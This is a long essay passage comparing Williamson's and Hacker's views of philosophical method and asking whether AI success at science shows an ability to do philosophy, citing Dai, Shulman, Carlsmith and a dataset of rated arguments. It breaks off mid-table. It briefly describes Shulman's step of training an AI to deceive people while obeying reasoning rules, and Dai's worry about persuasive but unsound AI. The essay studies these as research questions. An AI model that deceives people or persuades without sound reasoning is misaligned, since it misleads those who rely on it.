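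Bertrand Russell met this difficulty when he tried to derive mathematics from logic, because some of the principles he needed were not self-evident. In 1907 he argued that we believe such principles because we can see that their consequences are true. We are surer that two and two make four than of any axiom from which a logician might derive it. On this account, mathematicians support an axiom as physicists support a law of nature, by showing that it explains many separate facts. Williamson calls this method "abduction", or inference to the best explanation, and thinks philosophers can use it too.

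Hacker says that philosophy has no room for inferences to the best explanation, because descriptions of grammar do not postulate anything unobserved. This is not a good objection to Williamson's version of such inferences, since an axiom can unify facts about numbers without postulating a hidden mechanism. But a Wittgensteinian can say that mathematicians who choose an axiom are adopting a rule, and that its consequences show only how useful the rule is. The comparison with mathematics therefore helps Williamson only if mathematicians discover facts. Marconi thinks both sides move too quickly here. Hacker asserts without argument that logic and mathematics give us no substantive knowledge of the world, and, as Glock points out, Williamson cannot just assume that they do.

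Many subjects are too messy for exact laws, so scientists studying them build models, simplified examples whose behaviour they can work out precisely. To find out why species tend to have two sexes and not three, for example, biologists can invent rules for reproduction with three sexes and calculate what would go wrong. Philosophers build models too. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake. Each catches more by fishing heavily, whatever the other does, but if both fish heavily they empty the lake and end up with less than if both had held back. Models like this help to explain how people can each act rationally and all end up worse off.

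Williamson answers the complaint that philosophers have made no progress by pointing to their models. He says philosophers have much better models of knowledge and meaning than they had in 1950, and that computer scientists, economists and linguists use them. This is a fair answer to Hacker's remark that philosophers have "nothing to show". Hacker also says that philosophers cannot tolerate approximations, because "a mere approximation to sense is one form or another of nonsense". But a philosopher who models a person as knowing every logical consequence of what she knows is describing a simplified person, not talking nonsense. Hacker could reply that this is applied mathematics, and that the philosopher had to settle what counts as knowing before he could build the model. The models show that people trained as philosophers have added to knowledge, but they leave open whether philosophers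 can answer "What is knowledge?" by building models.

### Was Mars always either dry or not dry?

Williamson's best-known example in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* is the question "Was Mars always either dry or not dry?" Mars once had water on its surface, which is now dry. If it dried gradually, there was probably a time when it was neither clearly dry nor clearly not dry.

The answer depends on which theory of vagueness is right:

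| Theory | The time in between | Was Mars always either dry or not dry? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism, Williamson's own theory | Mars became dry at an exact moment, but we cannot know when | Yes |
| Supervaluationism | Neither "Mars is dry" nor "Mars is not dry" is true, but "Mars is dry or not dry" is true wherever we draw the line | Yes |
| Fuzzy logic | "Mars is dry" and "Mars is not dry" are each half true, and an "or" sentence is only as true as its truer part | Not completely |

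People who defend these theories all know what "dry" means, so knowing the word is not enough to answer the question. Williamson also points out that the question is about Mars, not about a word. Nobody spoke English when Mars was drying out, and whether the sentence "Mars is dry or not dry" was true then is a different question. Philosophers may need a theory of vague words to check their reasoning, but that does not mean they study words instead of the world, just as astronomers need a theory of telescopes but study stars.

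If Williamson is right, at least one philosophical question is about the world, and reminders of how we speak cannot answer it. Marconi thinks that Wittgenstein could accept much of this. Wittgenstein never thought that ordinary mastery of a language was enough to solve a philosophical problem. He compared many examples, invented imaginary tribes, and reflected at length. Marconi finds it hard to name a method that one philosopher allows and the other forbids. They differ over what their results are about. One such result is that whatever someone knows is true. For Williamson, this is a result about knowledge itself, which is part of reality. For Wittgenstein, there is only the physical world and our language with its rules, so a result that is not about the physical world must be about the rules.

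The fact that the question does not mention words also does little to help Williamson. "Every rod has a length" does not mention words either, and Wittgenstein thought it was a rule for talking about rods. Williamson can conclude from the wording that the question about Mars is about Mars only if he assumes that sentences of this kind describe what they seem to describe, which Wittgenstein denied.

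Hacker is dismissive of theories of vagueness. He lists Williamson's theory, that "all vagueness is merely epistemological", among the claims that break the rules of sense. A Wittgensteinian would probably ask what we still want to know about Mars once geologists have told us how much water it had in every century. He might add that we have no rule for calling a planet "dry" in borderline cases, and that we could make one if we needed it.

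This seems right about Mars, but someone who says that we have no rule for the borderline cases still has to say whether we may reason from "It was either dry or not dry" in those cases. Ordinary speech does not settle this, since we say "Either it's dry or it isn't" to make someone give a straight answer, but "It is and it isn't" about a damp towel. So we have to choose a logic, and simplicity seems a good reason to choose one over another. Carnap would have accepted this as a choice between rules, but Hacker thinks philosophers describe rules and do not make them. Even if nothing in the world is necessary, the Mars example is therefore a problem for the idea that a philosopher needs only an overview of the rules we already have.

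### Every vixen is a vixen

Some philosophers have thought that we cannot understand certain truths without being inclined to accept them. This would explain how philosophers could know things without observation, just by understanding the right sentences. Williamson tests the idea on about the least controversial sentence he can find, "Every vixen is a vixen", by imagining two native English speakers who reject it.

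Peter thinks that "Every vixen is a vixen" can be true only if there are some vixens. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes do not exist, so he concludes that the sentence is false. Stephen has unusual views about vagueness. He thinks that some of the animals from which foxes evolved were borderline cases, and that for such an animal even "If it is a vixen, it is a vixen" is not true. So he does not accept that every vixen is a vixen. Both men learned English in the usual way, and other speakers have no trouble talking to them. We might try to argue them out of their theories, but we would not think they needed to learn English.

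Williamson also has a real example. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published an argument against modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "If A, then B" and A. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. Another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. McGee considered this reasoning:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
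2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe the two premises but not the conclusion, because if Reagan had lost, Carter would almost certainly have won. Most logicians think the example is flawed. But it would be absurd to say that McGee, an expert on the logic of "if", does not understand the word.

A defender of the old idea can say that Peter and McGee are inclined to accept the sentences they reject, but that their theories hide the inclination. Williamson (2013), in *Replies to Trobok, Smokrović, and Miščević on the Philosophy of Philosophy*, disputes that understanding requires even a hidden inclination. If someone still rejects a sentence after years of careful thought, there is little reason, apart from the theory itself, to think they are inclined to accept it.

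The vixen argument weakens Hacker's claim that anyone who disagrees with the steps of his argument against private definition has not understood them. McGee understood modus ponens and disagreed with it, so disagreement does not prove misunderstanding. This holds whether or not there is necessity in the world.

The argument is much weaker against Wittgenstein's claim that such sentences express rules, because a chess player can state a rule wrongly and still play correctly. Similarly, Peter would be as puzzled as anyone if a neighbour told him that she had seen a vixen that was not a vixen. Williamson's own account of why Peter counts as a speaker of English is also close to Wittgenstein's view. He thinks speakers' interactions can hold a practice together without any set of beliefs that they all share, which recalls Wittgenstein's thread of overlapping fibres.

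### Conceptual truths and analytic truths

Hacker reviewed the book in 2009. He had hoped for an account of how great philosophers have worked, and complained that he got "tens of pages of reflection" on vixens (quoted in *P.M.S. Hacker and Timothy Williamson*, 2017). His most important objection is about history. Williamson uses "conceptual truth" and "analytic truth" interchangeably. He thinks that philosophers who considered their subject conceptual were looking for truths like "Vixens are female foxes", and argues that such truths cannot account for philosophy.

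Leiter Reports' *Peter Hacker Did Not Like Timothy Williamson's Book* quotes Hacker as saying that A. J. Ayer, at 26, was the only significant Oxford philosopher of that movement who thought that all philosophical propositions were analytic. The Vienna Circle's manifesto denied that there were any philosophical propositions. Strawson thought that material objects and persons are the basic particulars of our conceptual scheme, and Wittgenstein thought that there can be no private language. Hacker calls both claims conceptual truths and says that neither philosopher thought his was analytic.

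Philosophers who commented on the post disagreed about how much this matters. Constantine Sandis sided with Hacker and mentioned his observation that Wittgenstein used the word "analytic" only once in 18,000 pages of manuscript. Jonathan Ichikawa replied that Williamson was describing an idea still active in philosophy, not writing its history. David Papineau raised a harder problem. If our language commits us to substantial, non-analytic claims about the world, what entitles us to speak it rather than a language with different commitments?

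Hacker would reply that grammatical propositions make no claims about the world and so need no such entitlement. This reply works only if Wittgenstein was right that necessary statements are rules. So the historical objection shows that Williamson did not refute Hacker's view, but Hacker still needs the argument from necessity to answer Papineau's question.

Marconi similarly concludes that Williamson attacked a view somewhat different from Wittgenstein's. Williamson wrote that the philosophers he opposes have no argument "that has withstood the test of recent time", but he took Kripke's view of necessity for granted. Marconi suspects that even Williamson's discussion of analytic truths relies on it. Williamson concludes there that such truths need not be trivial, because some may state deep necessities in the nature of things. The familiar example is "Water is H2O", but a Wittgensteinian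 has already rejected that description of it. Williamson replies to Marconi and other philosophers sympathetic to Wittgenstein in a chapter of the second edition of *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, but Marconi has kept to his view. In *Dimenticare Wittgenstein?*, Marconi (2020) uses McGee's example to argue that it is far from clear that Wittgenstein's method fits Williamson's description of conceptual analysis.

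Marconi is right about the attack on analytic truths. But the Mars and vixen arguments also raise difficulties that do not depend on Kripke, and these are greater for Hacker than for Wittgenstein.

### What counts as evidence

A science needs evidence, and many philosophers say their evidence consists of "intuitions", such as the judgement that a man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock does not know the time. Williamson thinks the word only causes confusion. If an intuition is any judgement we make without conscious reasoning, then judging that it is raining when we see rain is an intuition too, and everyone relies on intuitions.

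Williamson thinks philosophers need no special faculty for thought experiments, and he has made the point by lying to his audiences. At the start of some lectures he said that he was not using PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint presentation had been a disaster. Later he admitted that he had never given one. Until then his listeners had believed, correctly and with good reason, that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation, but they had not known it, because they had inferred it from something false. Judging that these real people lacked knowledge takes the same ability as judging an imaginary case.

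A reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine objects that philosophers' judgements may still be less reliable than scientists'. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of him, and asked whether the copy would have thoughts. The reviewer would put more trust in a physicist's feeling that her calculator is working than in any philosopher's feeling about such a case. The worry is sensible, since people have had a lot of practice in judging who knows what, but none in judging cases like Davidson's.

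Daniel Dennett, who had already argued with Hacker about neuroscience, agrees with most of Williamson's view. Dennett (2019), in *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?*, compares philosophers at their best to theoretical physicists. They can work in an armchair, but they need to know a lot about what experimenters have found. He worries about philosophers who turn the opinions they share with their colleagues into a tidy system and think they have discovered the real nature of time or causation. He contrasts them with Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist who tried to write down the everyday physics of liquids as axioms. Hayes thought everyday physics was worth setting out clearly, even though he knew it was full of mistakes. For example, it implies that siphons cannot work and that nobody can sail upwind.

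Williamson (2019) says in *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology* that a philosopher's evidence is everything we know, including scientific findings. He adds that philosophers would be foolish to ignore relevant science, but that science often has nothing special to contribute to some questions, such as those about the first principles of logic.

Dennett's comparison also applies to Hacker, who could be describing the everyday theory of the mind just as Hayes described the everyday theory of liquids. Hacker would agree that he describes how we talk, but not that he describes a theory. People who think nobody can sail upwind have made a prediction that a sailor can prove wrong. But "Mental states lapse when we fall asleep" makes no obvious prediction about sleepers, so it is hard to say what a scientist would have to find to refute it.

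Williamson has also argued with Paul Horwich, most directly in *Reply to Horwich* (2010) and in a 2013 review of *Wittgenstein's Metaphilosophy*. Horwich thinks that philosophers go wrong when they expect, as scientists do, to find a simple principle behind a variety of facts. The example of mathematics gives Williamson a good answer. Set theorists derive almost all of mathematics from about ten axioms, which they looked for without experiments. So Horwich cannot object to the search for simple principles merely because philosophers lack the scientists' experiments. He would have to show for each subject that there is nothing simple to find. He does this fairly convincingly for truth, but the search could still succeed in other subjects.

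### When speakers are wrong about their own words

Williamson's later work raises a more direct problem for anyone who relies on what we would say. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, Williamson (2025) discusses the principle that a heap of sand minus one grain is still a heap. If we start with ten thousand grains and apply the principle repeatedly, we have to call a single grain a heap. Williamson thinks the principle is a *heuristic*, a mental shortcut that nearly always works, although it sounds like a rule for the word "heap" and some philosophers have called it a conceptual connection. We ignore small differences because reconsidering every classification after each slight change would take too much time and energy. He suggests that many philosophical paradoxes come from such shortcuts, much as visual illusions come from the shortcuts of our visual system.

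Williamson's diagnosis resembles Wittgenstein's remark that a puzzled man sees a law in the way we use a word and reaches a paradox by applying it. But Wittgenstein thought the man had misread how we use the word, whereas Williamson thinks the shortcut is part of how we use it and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

The difference is clearest in Williamson's account of "if". Practically everyone would say that "If my lottery ticket won, it lost" is false. Williamson holds that it is true if the ticket lost, because "If A, then C" is true whenever A is false or C is true. He thinks we reject it because we judge conditionals by supposing the first part and asking whether we would then accept the second. When we suppose that the ticket won, we reject "It lost".

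Hacker would surely say that if all competent speakers reject a sentence, a description of "if" that makes it true is a description of some other word. Against this, Williamson argues that our judgements about conditionals conflict with one another, so no account can respect them all. We treat "If she were here, she would be happy" and "If she were here, she would not be happy" as contradicting each other. But we accept both "If a number were both even and not even, it would be even" and "If a number were both even and not even, it would not be even", because each only repeats part of the supposition. Williamson recommends the simplest account that makes sense of our use of conditionals as a whole, and warns against "overfitting", or complicating a theory until it fits all the data, including the mistakes.

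The argument succeeds up to a point. If our habits with a word conflict, a philosopher cannot find the rules just by describing those habits. He has to decide which are rules and which are shortcuts, and other competent speakers may decide differently. But a Wittgensteinian can make such decisions without going as far as Williamson. He could say that the habit of treating opposite conditionals as contradictory does not apply when the supposition is impossible, and he could keep the everyday verdict about the lottery ticket. It is not obvious that simplicity should count for more than a verdict that nearly everyone shares. Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025) introduces Daniel Greco's review of Williamson's latest book as raising deep issues about method in analytic philosophy. Philosophers have no agreed way to measure how much a surprising conclusion counts against a theory.

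### Necessity again

In the same 2025 paper, Williamson comes close to the argument from necessity. According to the *Tractatus*, a sentence that could not have been false says nothing about the world. Williamson compares this with a modern theory on which what a sentence says is the set of possible situations in which it is true. All necessary truths then say the same thing, so philosophers and mathematicians seem to have nothing to find out.

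He replies that the theory has trouble with ordinary sentences too. "There are 17² tiles on the floor" and "There are 289 tiles on the floor" are true in exactly the same situations, because 17² is 289. But a woman who is bad at multiplication and has counted 17 tiles along each side of a square floor may know that the first is true without knowing that the second is. She learns something when she works out the product, although this rules out no possible situation that she had not already ruled out. Williamson thinks we can know one fact in several forms, so a necessary truth can be informative. He also insists that she is thinking about the floor, not about her words.

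This is a good objection to the *Tractatus*, though Williamson suggests the parallel without arguing for it in detail. It is less effective against the later Wittgenstein, who thought equations are rules for passing from one description to another. On that account, the woman uses the rule that 17 × 17 = 289 to replace her first description of the floor with another. Applying the rule takes work, which is why the result is new to her, and she can apply it while thinking only about the tiles.

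Hacker's closing complaint in 2009 was that Williamson says we can discover truths about reality by reflection alone but does not explain how. That is unfair, because *The Philosophy of Philosophy* offers an explanation. We are good at judging what would have happened if things had been different, for example that dropping the soup would have made a mess. Williamson argues that we can use this ability to find out what is necessary. We suppose that a statement is false and work out what would follow. If we reach a contradiction, the statement is necessary.

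If we suppose that gold is not the element with atomic number 79, we reach a contradiction only if we still assume, within the supposition, that gold is what chemists have found it to be. Williamson says that we do hold such facts fixed when we imagine how things might have been, although we let others vary, such as gold's price or whether anyone ever mined it. He takes this habit to be part of a reliable way of finding out what gold must be. A Wittgensteinian will say, as he did of water, that the habit is itself a rule for using the word. Both accounts fit the way we reason about gold, so Williamson needs some further reason to think that the habit reflects a necessity in the metal.

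## Would an AI system's success at science show that it can do philosophy?

Williamson models philosophy on mathematics, and AI systems have become very good at mathematics. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses two AI-written proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, released one on 23 November 2026, and its rival OpenAI later released the other.

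The conjecture is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If a table has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of even a very large table. The new theorem is that there is no comparably quick way to calculate the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions that the computer program Lean can check line by line.

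Not every kind of scientific success gives us reason to expect that an AI system will be good at philosophy. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it could not discuss a philosophical problem. The interesting case is a language model that can prove theorems and also talk about time, knowledge and belief. Does whatever makes it good at proving theorems also make it good at philosophy?

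### If philosophy is a science

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that if Williamson is right, an AI system's success at science would show that it can do philosophy. The argument has two parts. First, philosophers and scientists use largely the same methods, so an AI system that can carry out the methods of science should be able to carry out those of philosophy. Second, philosophers make progress through many small contributions rather than through a few visionaries, so many copies of a system could work on different parts of a philosophical problem at once, as they could in science. The post's author wants people to consider this argument but thinks Williamson is probably wrong.

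Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. Even if he is right, an AI system's success at one science would not show that it can do philosophy, because AI systems do much better at some sciences than at others. A system could excel at mathematics and still be a mediocre historian. Its failure at philosophy would be surprising only if it could do all the other sciences, including those in which answers are hard to check.

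Proving a theorem also takes a different ability from the one philosophy needs on Williamson's view. He accepts that philosophers can seldom prove anything, and compares them with mathematicians who choose axioms because of what the axioms explain. The systems that proved VP ≠ VNP started from axioms that mathematicians already accepted. An AI system that proposed a new principle, and persuaded scientists that it explained their results better than the old one, would be better evidence that AI can do his kind of philosophy.

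Using many copies of a system at once is also harder in philosophy than in mathematics. If a thousand copies try to prove a theorem, the proof checker Lean rejects every failed proof, and the developers need to look only at the rest. Lean can't check a thousand essays about free will, so someone has to judge which of them make progress. An engineer who is wrong about physics will sooner or later build something that doesn't work, but a person can be wrong about free will for a lifetime without any practical failure that exposes the mistake.

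### Wei Dai's doubt

Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, is suspicious of the idea that the same AI methods will work equally well for science and philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy with the hands in AI-generated pictures. Image generators could produce convincing landscapes while still drawing hands with six fingers or two thumbs. So a system can be much worse at one task than its success at others suggests.

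Engineers had good ways to improve the hands that image generators drew, and Dai later noted that the generators had become a lot better at them. Anyone can recognise a bad hand, photographers can take more pictures of good ones, and we know how hands work. But Dai thinks philosophy lacks these advantages. Good examples are scarce among the many texts that people call philosophy, and nobody can quickly produce more. We have no explicit understanding of what makes philosophical reasoning good, so we can't easily tell whether a system is improving.

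A commenter replied that AI systems may learn philosophy by default, from the existing literature and from people's judgements of their answers. He thought that if they did not, we would notice and not rely on them, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. He underestimates how hard it is to recognise bad philosophy. Able philosophers believed in sense data for decades, and Hacker thinks the same confusion has returned under another name. Dai worries that AI systems could become very persuasive without becoming good philosophers.

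Another commenter, on the LessWrong post, asked why people have formal theories of mathematics and science but nothing like them for philosophy. The example from science was Solomonoff induction, an ideal rule for making predictions. It considers every computer program that could have produced our observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and combines their predictions according to those weights. Nobody can carry this out, but it gives a precise meaning to the idea that simple explanations are better. Williamson could answer that physicists made excellent progress for three centuries before Ray Solomonoff proposed the rule in the 1960s, although they could use experiments to find their mistakes.

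Dai and Hacker agree that philosophers have no stock of settled results like that of the sciences. Dai thinks this is because we do not yet understand how people make progress on philosophical questions, though we might come to understand it. Hacker thinks there are no such results to collect. If Hacker is right, the shortage of good examples may be less serious than Dai fears, because everyone who speaks a language correctly gives examples of the rules that philosophers have to describe.

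### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, has a plan that does not require us to recognise good philosophy directly. He explained it in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice and runs a podcast. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had asked how anyone could train AI systems to help with questions such as "What is time?", since there is no obvious way to tell them when they are right. In outline, the plan is:

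1. Write down possible rules for good reasoning in ordinary language. Shulman's examples include using modus ponens, stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, and asking whether we would say the same if the political interests involved were reversed.
2. Have AI systems reason according to different sets of rules, with another AI system judging whether they keep to them.
3. Compare their answers to questions whose answers we can find out, and keep the rules that do best. The set should be small and simple, so that nobody can hide the desired conclusions in it.
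4. Train a system to deceive people while keeping to the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
5. Use the rules on questions whose answers we cannot check.

Shulman offers some evidence that the right rules can make a big difference. When other researchers repeat studies from leading scientific journals, they get the original result only about half the time. But some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results, and he says these studies hold up about as well as they should.

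He also suggests testing whether the rules work on very hard questions by giving a system only the information that people had in 1900 and seeing whether it forecasts quantum mechanics. He admits that history contains few independent tests of this kind. Correcting a system's forecast about quantum mechanics, for instance, also gives it a hint about nuclear weapons.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan for philosophical AI. In this version, the competing systems follow different "epistemic constitutions". One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while another might give more weight to simple theories. The blogger thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral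 questions.

One of the blogger's reasons is that evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, not for doing philosophy, and the ability to do philosophy came with the intelligence that this required. So philosophical ability might also come with the intelligence that AI systems need for science. The analogy shows that an ability can develop for one purpose and serve another. But evolution also produced philosophers who have disagreed for more than two thousand years, so we might expect AI systems that developed in the same way to disagree too.

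The blogger admits that the best ways of reasoning about checkable questions may not be the best for philosophy. One commenter on Forethought's site replied that we should adjust for the difference and ask whether the systems' philosophical standards are plausible in themselves. The blogger agreed that we should add to the test some philosophical questions whose answers we are confident of. The commenter thought this left open how to decide which answers are right.

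### Carlsmith on extending our concepts

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity) thinks that some philosophy may have no right answers of the kind that Shulman's plan assumes. He says that philosophers, among other things, work out how our concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. AI systems will often have to do this, because they will meet situations unlike those in their training.

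One of his examples is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Our present moral practices may not settle this, and people could extend them in more than one way. There may be no objectively correct way, but we could still care which one an AI system chooses, because we want it to extend our concepts as we would. Carlsmith concludes that teaching philosophy to AI systems may be less like teaching them science or mathematics, where all rational beings might reach similar practices, and more like bringing them up in a culture.

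Carlsmith separates being able to do philosophy in a human way from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to, but thinks it will be harder to ensure that they do. If so, a system's success at science could be evidence that it can reason as we would about a new case, but would be little evidence that it will. For example, a superb alien mathematician might understand our concept of cruelty but have no inclination to use it.

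This is close to Wittgenstein's view that concepts can be useful or useless but not accurate. But Carlsmith is mainly interested in cases our present rules do not cover, whereas Hacker thinks philosophers should describe the rules we have. Schroeder and Preston think there is no correct answer in one such case, the machine that copies a person. A Wittgensteinian would therefore say that much of what Carlsmith wants from AI systems is a decision someone has to make on our behalf about how to go on, rather than a discovery.

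Dai, replying to Carlsmith, asks whose way of doing philosophy an AI system should follow. People disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be mistaken. We seem to have to choose between imposing our own tradition on everyone else and reproducing every tradition, mistakes included, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith compares Dai's question to the familiar one of whose values an AI system should have, and does not try to settle it.

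### Is success at science irrelevant?

One could infer three different answers from what Wittgenstein and Hacker wrote about philosophy and science. An AI system's success at science might be irrelevant, misleading or partly useful as evidence that it can do philosophy. Neither philosopher published these conclusions about AI.

The argument that success at science is irrelevant to philosophy is that a philosophically puzzled person does not lack information. Wiblin's example is "What is time?", the question that troubled Augustine. An AI system with an excellent record in physics could explain atomic clocks to him, but he needed only to compare two uses of "measure" that he already knew.

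If this is right, step 3 of Shulman's plan has a gap. Two AI systems could answer questions about eclipses, proteins and prime numbers equally well even though only one of them would repeat Augustine's mistake. We could not tell from those answers which one to trust with his puzzle.

But the argument shows only that scientific *results* are irrelevant. Someone who has succeeded at science has also learned to notice when a conclusion does not follow, and Augustine needed that ability to find the unstated premise in his own reasoning. The argument also assumes that there are no philosophical facts to find, which depends on Wittgenstein's account of necessity. If Williamson is right that philosophers can discover necessary truths about time, a system that is good at discovering things may have an advantage in philosophy.

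Shulman could also fill the gap, as Bentham's Bulldog suggested, by adding philosophical questions to the test. Augustine's puzzle and the paradox about "confirm" that Carnap resolved would be good choices, since Wittgensteinians and their opponents can agree about what went wrong in both. They would not agree about whether Mars was always either dry or not dry. Williamson would mark "Yes" as correct, while a Wittgensteinian would give the mark to a system that asked what rule we have for borderline cases. Whoever chooses the questions and marks the answers therefore has to decide first what philosophy is.

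### The habit of answering

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein blamed metaphysics on philosophers' habit of trying to answer questions the way science does. A Wittgensteinian might expect AI systems to acquire this habit from their training. To train a "reasoning" model, developers give it many problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at each, a program checks them, and the developers adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This process does not reward the model for examining whether a problem makes sense.

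"Where does the flame go when someone blows out a candle?" has the same form as a question about where a person has gone, but a flame does not leave for another place. A model that had learned to find an answer to every question might reply that the flame goes into the surrounding air as heat. Some of the physics is right, but the reply accepts that the flame went somewhere. Similarly, a system that had learned to forecast might give a 70% probability that memories are things stored in the brain. Hacker would say that the system had given a probability without first finding out what the question means.

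There is some evidence that language models accept questions they should reject. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) lists rejecting invalid premises among the important gaps that remain as models' benchmark scores rise. A false premise is easier to expose than a conceptual confusion, because one relevant fact is enough. So a model that accepts false premises is likely to accept confused questions too.

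*ArgGYM* (2026) offers evidence about how far the effects of training on checkable problems carry over to other tasks. Its problems require defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we may conclude that he can fly, but we have to withdraw this if we learn that he is a penguin. After training, a model solved more than twice as many complete problems as before. It also improved on tests in ordinary English that spell out the rules, the exceptions and which rule takes priority.

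But the model did not improve on Belief-R, a test that requires revising an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it. It almost never did this, before or after training. On 440 yes-or-no questions about a similar kind of reasoning, from another test, its score fell by two points. On one type of problem in the training set, only 1 of its 2,480 attempts earned a reward, and it still could not solve such problems after training.

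That failure shows why a habit of answering could be hard to remove. Developers can only reward what a model sometimes does, so they will have little to reward if it hardly ever responds to a puzzle by examining the question. The experiment used a single training run, and its problems were not philosophical, but it counts against assuming that practice at one kind of reasoning improves every other kind.

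The habit comes from the choice of training problems, however, not from science. Developers could include defective questions and reward models for rejecting them. Scientists sometimes have to reject questions. Chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston a piece of wood contains, and Einstein stopped asking which of two distant events *really* happened first. An AI system that could do science at that level would have learned to examine questions as well as answer them. VP ≠ VNP does not test this ability, because mathematicians had given the question a precise sense decades before any AI system attempted it.

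Shulman's plan could also mislead through the rules it selects. Simple theories usually predict better than complicated ones that fit every past observation, so a contest on scientific questions will probably favour systems that choose simple theories. If we then asked the winner about "If my lottery ticket won, it lost", it might follow Williamson's simple account of "if" and contradict nearly every speaker.

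The winner's record in science shows only that simplicity is a good guide to what will happen. The dispute is about whether simplicity is also a good guide to what our words mean, so anyone who cites the record in support of Williamson's answer assumes his view of philosophy without arguing for it. Shulman's first example of a good rule, modus ponens, raises a similar problem. It would pass any test on checkable questions, but this would not tell us what to say about McGee's example of Reagan and Anderson.

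### What carries over

The most plausible of the three verdicts is that success at science is partly useful. Some abilities needed in science are also useful in philosophy, on any view of what philosophy is. Carlsmith mentions logic and mathematics, lawyers' analytic reasoning, good forecasters' humility, and poets' feeling for language. Hacker's own arguments have many steps, and one bad inference can ruin them. Carnap found two ideas behind the word "confirm" partly by careful inference.

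Knowing how to use technical terms also helps in philosophy, as Hacker's advice about infinite sets implies. A system that can prove new theorems about such sets certainly knows how mathematicians use their words, which few philosophers do. Similarly, Einstein knew that he had to examine the phrase "at the same time" because he understood a difficulty in physics. An AI system that knew every science well might notice confusions that nobody else could see.

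Shulman expects AI systems to help by separating factual claims from the moral claims people attach to them. His example is the argument that women should not enter a profession because they did not want to. If that had been true, there would have been no need to keep them out. A Wittgensteinian can welcome this help, since it removes the empirical questions and makes the conceptual ones easier to see.

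Hacker allows philosophers to debate what we should do on moral questions, and language models seem to be good at parts of that debate. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that they match or outperform human experts at picking out the morally relevant facts of a case and weighing moral considerations. An earlier test, MoReBench, had found them limited at such reasoning, but the newer paper attributes much of the difference to how researchers elicited the models' answers.

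Shulman's plan could therefore filter out systems that reason carelessly, ignore evidence, or change their standards to suit their side. Such systems would be bad at any kind of philosophy. But the plan would not help us choose between careful systems that disagree about what philosophy is. Hacker and Williamson disagree about this, yet both reason carefully and would probably pass.

### Judging philosophical arguments

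We can also test directly whether models that do better in general are better at judging philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 criticisms of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and other subjects. Human raters scored each criticism from 0 to 1 for qualities such as clarity and correctness, and gave it an overall score. The researchers then asked language models to do the same.

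One example is about the claim that we cannot deduce what ought to be from what is. It tries to refute this claim as follows:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated this objection 0.9 overall, but none of the three human raters gave it more than 0.05. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. Only the second premise commits us to a view about what Bertie ought to do. The model went wrong because the word "ought" appeared in the first premise and it gave too little attention to how the word was used there. Wittgenstein thought that philosophers make this kind of mistake very often.

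The main measure uses pairs of criticisms of the same position. If a model ranks a pair in the opposite order to the main human rater, its error is the difference between her two scores. For example, if she gives one criticism 0.9 and the other 0.2, a model that ranks the second higher has an error of 0.7 for that pair. Random guessing gives an average error of 0.173 over 255 positions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an average error of 0.080. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones.

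This supports the expectation that abilities carry over, since nobody built these models specifically to judge philosophical arguments. But the models may have benefited from clues unrelated to philosophy. Cooper and colleagues point out that most of the criticisms that AI models wrote were weak, while most of the long ones that the researchers wrote were strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising the writing style.

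The more surprising result is about "thinking", the long working-out that some models can do before they answer. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with thinking and without it. Thinking helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one, and the changes were mostly too small to distinguish from chance:

| Model | Error without thinking | Error with thinking |
|---|---|---|
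| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Magistral Small (compared with Mistral Small) | 0.165 | 0.150 |

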